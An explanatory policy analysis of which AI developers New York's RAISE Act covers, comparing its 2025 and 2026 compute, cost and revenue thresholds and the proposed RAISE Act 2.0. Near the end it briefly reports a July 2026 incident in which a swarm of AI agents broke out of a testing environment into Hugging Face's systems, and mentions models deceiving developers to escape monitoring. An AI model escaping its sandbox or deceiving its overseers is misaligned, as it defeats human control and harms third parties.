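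### The well-funded lab without revenue

Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, resembles the lab in the second row. In July 2026 it had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia had just invested an undisclosed amount, which Safe Superintelligence said would let it multiply its computing tenfold within 12 months. By late August it had raised a total of $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

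The company's training compute is unknown, so it may not have passed 10^26 operations. The planned expansion makes it more likely that the company will. If its largest run so far used 2 × 10^25 operations, a run of the same length with ten times as much computing power would use 2 × 10^26.

Even with a model that large, the company might have had no duties under the June 2025 text, because that text required a link to New York. Globes reports that the company's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. A $150 million model that it trained and used only in those places would have been outside the June text. The 2026 text kept this limit, so a company like this can also avoid the lighter duties as long as it keeps its model out of New York.

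Once the company offered its model to New Yorkers, the spending test in the June text would have subjected it to the full duties, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Under the 2026 text, it needs to publish only the basic report. A New York bill from late 2026 targets labs like this one.

### The cheap run above 10^26 operations

Only the 2026 text covers the two companies with $60 million training runs, because it sets no minimum training cost. Each company's duties depend on its revenue.

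At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost $60 million if an H100 rents for about 86 cents an hour. That rate was very low for 2025, but costs are falling. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029.

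If the cost fell at a steady rate between those two figures, it would drop by about 27.5% a year:

| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to pass both 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 10^26 |
| 2025 | $112 million | 10^26 |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $59 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $43 million | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |

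On this path, the $60 million run becomes realistic in 2027, the year the Act takes effect. By 2029, a developer could use three times the threshold amount of computation and still be exempt under the old test.

The projection is uncertain because the article attributes the fall in cost partly to better algorithms. These usually reduce the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, but only cheaper hardware or better use of it lowers the cost of performing 10^26 operations.

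The article's supporting example is also weaker than it looks. It reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10^26 operations for "only a few tens of millions of dollars". At the assumed speed, a cost of $40 million would work out to about 58 cents per H100-hour. Either Anthropic paid far less for computing than a typical cloud customer, or it trained the model with well under 10^26 operations.

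Still, the direction of the change is fairly clear, and it matters most for companies with large revenue that are not among the leading AI labs. A phone maker or an internet company, for example, might spend $60 million training one general-purpose model for its own products. It would have had no duties under the 2025 version, but from 2027 it would have to publish a safety framework, provide risk summaries and register with the state.

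The change is minor for the small company, which has only the lighter duties. Few companies were in this position when California adopted the same definitions. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26 operations.

### A small lab with a rich parent

If a company with $5 billion in revenue buys the small company, the 2026 text's affiliate rule moves the small company from the lighter duties to the heavier ones, even if its model, its staff and the risk it poses stay the same.

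Revenue didn't matter under the 2025 texts, so the purchase would have made no difference. Adding the parent's training costs to the lab's wouldn't have changed the result for this model either, because at $60 million it wasn't a frontier model, whoever owned it.

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has revenue far above $500 million, but DeepMind also differs from a startup in its own size and the size of its models. DeepSeek is closer in size to a startup. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, which would probably make the two companies affiliates. Their combined revenue is not public, and it isn't clear whether DeepSeek has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

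Nvidia has invested in Safe Superintelligence, but its revenue, which is many times the threshold, probably doesn't count toward the company's. An investor without control isn't an affiliate. Dina quotes the company's description of the investment as "substantial", but the announcement described a long-term partnership and gave no sign that Nvidia had taken control.

The New York State Senate's amending bill doesn't define control. A majority of voting shares would surely qualify, but an investor with 30% of the shares and a veto over major decisions would be a harder case. For a lab with little revenue of its own, whether such an investor has control could determine whether the lab needs a safety framework.

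### Distilled models

The company with 20 distilled models narrowly qualified as a large developer under both 2025 texts, because each model cost more than $5 million and together they cost $102 million. Under the 2026 text it has no duties, not even the lighter ones. The computation threshold applies to each model separately, so the operations used for all 20 aren't added together. At $2 per chip-hour, $5.1 million buys about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and each model would need about 27 times as much computation to pass the threshold.

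The case of a company that only distills and had spent more than $100 million may have been mostly theoretical. DeepSeek, which prompted the distillation clause, is the nearest real example, but it also trains its own models, and how much of its training relied on other companies' outputs is disputed. There is also no public figure for its total spending on models that would have met the clause's conditions.

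A large lab's own distilled model is much more common. A lab that spends $20 million on one at the same prices can use about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly a seventh of the threshold. Both 2025 texts treated such a model as a frontier model, so the lab had to test it, protect its weights and report safety incidents involving it. The 2026 text does not treat it as a frontier model, even though the lab is still a large frontier developer because of its other models.

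The change also affects which incidents the lab must report. Suppose thieves steal the small model's weights and use the model to help make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. Under the 2026 text, a critical safety incident has to involve a frontier model. The small model isn't one, so the lab would not have to report the theft or the deaths, though it would if they had involved the larger teacher model. The June 2025 text would have required the lab to report the theft, even before anyone died, if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm.

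The state office that runs the Act might recover some of this information, because the amendment lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask large frontier developers whether they have released distilled versions of their frontier models and how they tested those versions. This request would apply only to companies the Act already covers, so it would not reach a company that only distills models.

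### Capable models below the threshold

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was outside all three texts unless it met the 2025 distillation clause. *Inkling* (2026) describes a recent example. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released Inkling's weights on July 15, 2026.

Inkling has 975 billion weights but uses only 41 billion of them, its active weights, for each token, a word or piece of a word. The company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens. Researchers commonly estimate pretraining computation at six operations per active weight per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it:

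6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about a ninth of the 10^26 threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which counts under the 2026 text, but reinforcement learning would have to use about eight times as much computation as pretraining for the model to reach the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the pretraining would cost about $15 million.

The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was negotiating with investors for $1 billion or more, in a deal that would value it at no less than $40 billion. Its revenue is not known, but that doesn't affect whether it is covered as long as all of its models stay below 10^26 operations.

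For other models, public information doesn't settle the question. Reflection AI, a New York company with billion-dollar computing agreements, unveiled its first open model, Beam, in October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) gives its size as 501 billion weights. If Beam used all of its weights for every token, pretraining would pass 10^26 operations at about 33 trillion tokens. If it used a tenth of them, pretraining would need about 330 trillion tokens to pass that number. Reflection also trained Beam with intensive reinforcement learning, which would add to the operation count.

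Beam could therefore belong in the last row of the table or, if its training also cost enough, in the second. If Beam is above the threshold, Reflection will be a frontier developer when the Act takes effect in January 2027, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Reflection would then have to report critical safety incidents involving Beam, but it probably wouldn't have to publish a report on Beam itself, since that duty applies when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

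According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 argued that a bill with fixed thresholds could regulate routine development while missing smaller models that gained worrying abilities through efficient training. An early version of SB 53 partly addressed this by letting California's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer through regulations. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and New York's office doesn't have it either.

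A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also more companies. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic, which set a threshold of 10^25 operations. He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Inkling's pretraining alone would put it just over that threshold.

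Sacks's argument also applies to New York's threshold, but over a longer period. If the cost of computation keeps falling by 27.5% a year, 10^26 operations will cost the same after about seven years as 10^25 did at the start.

### Did the 2026 amendment narrow coverage?

The amendment's revenue test brings in companies with large revenue and cheap training runs, which the old definition left out because it depended on spending. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless states that the amendment "narrows the scope" of the developers with additional obligations, and many other accounts describe it similarly. The firm calls the old definition "compute-based". If that definition had depended only on the number of operations, adding a revenue test could have removed developers but not added any.

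There is still a good argument that coverage narrowed, because the duties the amendment removed mattered more than those it added. The labs it freed from the heavier duties had spent more than $100 million on training, so they could be working on the most advanced models. The labs it added had spent less. A high-revenue company with a $60 million model may also soon train a $150 million one, and the old test would then have covered it anyway. Small developers mostly gained duties that a normal product page would satisfy, and the main penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

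Whether that was a bad trade depends partly on the threshold's purpose. The case for using revenue is that safety frameworks need permanent staff, and a company with steady sales can keep paying them, while a startup may have spent most of its money on one training run. The Carnegie Endowment similarly says California's two thresholds are meant to cover the largest developers without burdening smaller companies. Revenue is also easier to check than compute cost, because companies already record their sales.

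One reply is that a model's risk doesn't depend on its developer's sales. Someone can steal the weights of an unsold model, and a lab can lose control of a model that it uses only for research. Sales give some indication of how many people use a model, but not when the developer gives the weights away. Thinking Machines and Reflection have both done this, so their models could spread widely while earning them very little.

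Inability to pay is also a weak reason to exempt the richest startups. Even the $562,000 first-year cost calculated earlier from Rinehart's highest estimate is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised. A test that combined revenue with money raised from investors would measure ability to comply better than revenue alone. Inability to pay is a much better reason to exempt the small company with the $60 million run, which might have no money left after training.

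Exempting rich labs with low revenue also works against one of the main purposes of laws like SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's law aims to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A lab below the revenue threshold doesn't have to disclose how it assesses those risks, even if its model is among the most advanced. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover as one of the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

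Another objection to any threshold is that companies may try to stay under it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that they will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid $500 million in revenue. Companies seem unlikely to avoid the revenue threshold often, because they would have to give up sales, or go through a restructuring that the affiliate rule might defeat, to avoid comparatively small compliance costs. Staying below 10^26 is more plausible for a developer that can get the abilities it wants with less computation, as Thinking Machines may have done for reasons unrelated to the law.

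Coverage arguably widened because more developers now have at least some duties. Under the June 2025 text, a developer just above 10^26 operations could have had none. Now it has at least the lighter duties, from the start of training. Even the lighter duties may require a developer to tell the state within 72 hours if it learns that its model has deceived it to escape monitoring. The office could also use its power over reporting to ask small developers for more.

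This argument gets stronger as training costs fall. By the think tank's projection, every run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024, so removing the cost test would have added no developers. In 2029, removing it would add every developer whose largest general-purpose model used between 10^26 and about 3.2 × 10^26 operations.

"Narrowed" fairly describes the change for well-funded labs with little revenue and for distilled models. It is wrong for companies with high revenue and cheap training runs, and it will probably become less accurate for the Act as a whole. How far it holds for the heavier duties in 2027 depends on how many low-revenue labs have runs above $100 million, and how many high-revenue companies have passed 10^26 operations without ever spending that much on a run. Nobody can yet count either group from public information.

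## Autumn 2026: registration opens and a spending test is proposed again

New York will soon publish a list of large frontier developers, the first public record of which companies accept that the revenue test covers them. On November 10, 2026, the state's new AI office opened an online portal where these companies must register by January 1, 2027, the day the Act takes effect. About two weeks earlier, Gounardes introduced a bill that would bring back a spending test.

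The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul announced the hire on September 21. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company.

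### What a company must declare

Under the 2026 text, as printed by the New York State Senate, each large frontier developer files a disclosure statement that gives:

- its name and every other name it does business under
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its major owners
- three people whom the state can contact.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more.

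This information could help the state apply the affiliate rule, because it shows which larger companies might control a lab. But the state gets it only from companies that register. If a lab with little revenue wrongly decides that its biggest investor doesn't control it, the lab won't file a statement, and the state won't learn about the investor that way.

The Act doesn't require the statement to include revenue or training computation, the two facts that determine whether a company has to register. DIGIT can ask for more information in the statement, so it could add both, but it would get the figures only from companies that had already accepted that the Act covers them.

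Registered companies also share the cost of running the Act "pro rata", but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. If the work cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. If shares were proportional to revenue, a company with half the group's revenue would pay $3 million. Either way, each registered company has a financial reason to want others to register too.

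### Who decides whether a company qualifies

Each company decides for itself whether it meets the definitions, because the Act sets no procedure for DIGIT to determine who is covered. If DIGIT thinks a company should have registered, it can impose the $1,000-a-day penalty only after notice and a hearing. At the hearing, the company could presumably argue that it falls below one of the thresholds. For the larger fines, the attorney general would have to show in court that the company is a large frontier developer.

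A full year without registering would cost a company $365,000 plus its unpaid share of expenses. The $365,000 is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register, so it's a weak incentive. The larger fines for failing to publish a safety framework matter more, since a company that wrongly considers itself exempt probably won't publish one.

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She had chosen its leader and was still hiring staff. In September, her office had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development, Spangler reports. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train a model, so an employee's report might be the state's best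 chance of learning that an unregistered company has trained one with more than 10^26 operations.

The state has said little about how it will treat companies that don't register. A spokesperson declined to give specifics, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The deadline is awkward for companies with revenue close to $500 million, which won't have final accounts for 2026 by then. A company with a frontier model that has earned $480 million by mid-December could register early and perhaps pay a share of the costs unnecessarily, or wait for its final accounts. If those accounts took 90 days and showed $505 million, the company could owe $90,000 in daily penalties.

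The state will have no list of frontier developers below the revenue threshold, because they don't have to register. It might first learn of one when the developer publishes a report on a new model, so it might not know about a lab that hasn't released anything.

No public record yet shows which companies have registered. Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must. That is a safe inference from their size, but the Act doesn't name any company. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state's announcement hadn't identified any registrants as of November 12, and the portal was behind a login.

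DIGIT must publish the names of companies that have filed, though the Act sets no date for the first list. A missing name will be hard to interpret, because the company might have too little revenue, no model above 10^26 operations or no model with a link to New York, or it might be ignoring the law.

### What DIGIT can change by rule

Davis Wright Tremaine says the amended Act gives the Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". That fits DIGIT's power over reporting, but its power over which developers the Act covers is narrower. DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement" the Act, which should let it explain terms the legislature left vague, but it can't use a rule to replace a number in the law.

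Another part of the Act supports this reading. DIGIT may designate a federal law or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least roughly as strict as New York's, and developers can then follow that document instead. The legislature expressly let the office approve a substitute for this requirement but included no similar clause for the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million.

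DIGIT's interpretation of the Act could still move some companies from one tier to the other, even with the $500 million threshold unchanged. For example, a company with $5 billion in revenue might own 30% of the voting shares in a lab that has a frontier model and $20 million in revenue. If DIGIT defined control as owning more than half of the voting shares, the lab would probably have only the lighter duties. If it set the line at 25%, the lab would have to register and have a safety framework. A company that disagreed could ask a court to decide whether the rule fit the Act.

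DIGIT could also clarify how to count sales between affiliates and whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the operations used to train the original. Its power to consider additional reporting requirements might let it ask every frontier developer to disclose its training computation. This would give the state a list of the smaller developers, although the Act's main penalty clause wouldn't apply to a smaller developer that refused.

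DIGIT has to persuade the legislature to make any change that goes beyond interpretation. Its yearly report, due from January 1, 2028, must include "recommended updates to this article, if any". The Act doesn't limit these recommendations, so DIGIT could propose a lower computation threshold, a different revenue figure or a new clause on distilled models. The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both chambers and the heads of two technology committees, none of whom has to act on it.

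The report can't include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. If DIGIT recommended a new threshold based on a few private companies' training runs, it might have to leave out the figures that best supported the change.

### RAISE Act 2.0

In May 2026, without waiting for a DIGIT report, Gounardes introduced a bill to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists it as still in committee. The bill concerned "large frontier developers", the group the revenue test defines. In late October, he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed Senate bill S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, which has its own coverage test.

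The new bill would apply to "covered developers", which StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes as companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion developing them over a three-year period. The definition is meant to close a potential gap for well-funded companies that haven't yet released a public product, such as the lab without revenue that the 2026 amendment moved to the lighter duties.

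Covered developers would have much heavier duties than under the current Act. They would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, assess risks every 90 days, and notify the state within 72 hours of a significant increase in risk or in research automation. Independent examiners licensed by the state would check their safety practices. DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

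Fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. A 30-day first violation could therefore cost $30 million, whereas the current Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. With duties and fines this heavy, it matters more which companies fall just above the threshold.

#### How the new test compares with the old one

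The 2025 and 2026 proposals both measure spending, but they differ in more than the amount:

| | June 2025 text | RAISE Act 2.0, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Over $100 million | Over $1 billion |
| Period | No limit | Three years |
| Spending that counts | Computing for the final training runs of frontier models, at published cloud prices | Spending on the development of frontier models |

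The three-year period would let a company drop out of the covered group. For example, a lab that spends $600 million in one year, $300 million in the next and $200 million in the third has a three-year total of $1.1 billion. If it spends $100 million in the fourth year, its latest three-year total falls to $600 million, and it is no longer covered. Under the June 2025 text, a company that had passed $100 million stayed above it permanently.

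News coverage of the bill doesn't make clear which costs count as development. The term could cover only computing, or also salaries, data, experiments and failed runs. Its definition could matter more than the tenfold increase in the amount.

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about $500 million, or 10%, of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At another lab with the same split, $1 billion of research computing would include about $100 million of final runs. A $1 billion test that counted all research computing would then be about as easy to reach as the old $100 million test, apart from the time limit. If only final runs counted, the new threshold would be ten times as high as the old one, and even OpenAI would have needed two years to reach it at its 2024 rate. The estimate covers one company in one year, so other labs could differ widely.

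A broad definition could also cover labs that the 2025 test missed. For example, a lab might spend $400 million a year on development, including $40 million on one final training run that uses more than 10^26 operations. After three years it would have spent $1.2 billion and would be a covered developer. Under the June 2025 text it would have had no duties, because none of its models cost more than $100 million to train.

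Conversely, a lab with no revenue might spend $300 million in total, half of it on one final training run above 10^26 operations. It was a large developer under the June 2025 text but would be well below the new threshold. The RAISE Act 2.0 would therefore restore full duties only for the richest labs that lost them in 2026. Neither StateScoop nor BKReader mentions a return of the clause on distilled models.

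#### Beside the revenue test or in place of it?

The reports also leave open how the spending test would fit with the revenue test. A rule requiring companies to pass both would defeat the bill's stated purpose, since a lab without revenue would still be exempt. That leaves two main possibilities: either test could be enough, or spending could replace revenue. Four invented frontier developers show the difference:

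| Annual revenue | Development spending over three years | Covered if either test is enough | Covered if spending replaces revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $10 million | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $5 billion | $200 million | Yes | No |
| $10 million | $300 million | No | No |

The choice affects only companies like the one in the third row, which earn a lot but spend relatively little on frontier models. StateScoop calls the definition "expanded", which suggests the bill is meant to add companies rather than release any. Alternatively, the bill might leave the current duties in place and give covered developers a separate, heavier set. The company in the third row would then keep its safety framework but have none of the new duties.

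#### The case for the bill and the likely objections

Ben Snyder, Encode's director of state policy, told StateScoop that competition to build more advanced systems was outpacing the science of making them safe. Snyder cited a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Snyder added that "every major frontier company" had seen its models take actions they weren't supposed to.

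The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a model can do damage before its developer releases it, which weakens the case for waiting until a company has sales to regulate it. It is weaker evidence for the $1 billion test, because the biggest AI companies already exceed $500 million in revenue. New York could give them stricter duties on internal testing without changing its threshold.

The spending test may also miss some of the labs it is meant to cover. If the new bill keeps the current Act's requirement that a model have a link to New York, a lab could spend $5 billion on an unreleased model in California and have no duties in New York. Companies with no public product are the most likely to benefit from this exemption, so covering them would probably also require changing the geographic limit.

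The new test's three-year limit addresses the American Innovators Network's complaint about lifetime spending in the 2025 test, and few startups will ever spend $1 billion in three years. The group also claimed that the 2025 test counted all research. That was wrong, but it could be true of the new test if "development" includes experiments.

Private labs also don't have to publish what they spend, and only companies that already considered themselves covered would file the proposed quarterly reports. DIGIT might have to rely on news of fundraising and large computing contracts to identify other covered companies.

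#### The bill's prospects

The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on November 2, according to BKReader. It belongs to the 2025–2026 legislative session, so unless both chambers pass it by the end of December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027 under a new number. They could change the definition of a covered developer when they do.

Hochul's position will matter because her December 2025 rewrite removed the spending test from the original Act. Bot Mutiny reports that when the state announced the registration portal, it promised that she would "continue exploring ways to build on the RAISE Act". That wording doesn't commit her to a spending test.

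### Federal proposals that could displace New York's threshold

Congress could make New York's choice of threshold irrelevant by overriding the Act with federal law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would ban states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

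The RAISE Act would probably be at risk under such a ban, even though most of its duties concern disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. If that disclosure rule counts as regulating development, New York's required safety frameworks could count too. The RAISE Act 2.0 would be at greater risk because it limits the computing power used for training, which regulates development directly.

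The draft bill also has its own measures on catastrophic risk, so federal definitions would determine which developers they cover. Critics quoted by Gizmodo objected that the bill would displace state laws while relying on future federal testing and oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist". If the ban on state laws took effect before those frameworks, developers could temporarily have no catastrophic-risk duties under either state or federal law.

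A federal threshold could differ greatly from New York's, as did the 10^25 threshold in a draft that David Sacks criticized in October 2026. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. Such a law might not reach as far as Sacks feared if it included a revenue test like New York's, which could exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

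The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Spangler reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court that were inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order doesn't by itself suspend the RAISE Act. In September 2026, a White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

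That complaint is weak against New York's current coverage definitions, which are almost the same as California's. It would be stronger against the RAISE Act 2.0, under which a lab with $2 billion in development spending and no revenue could face outside examiners, quarterly reports and limits on its computing power. The same lab would have only light duties in California.
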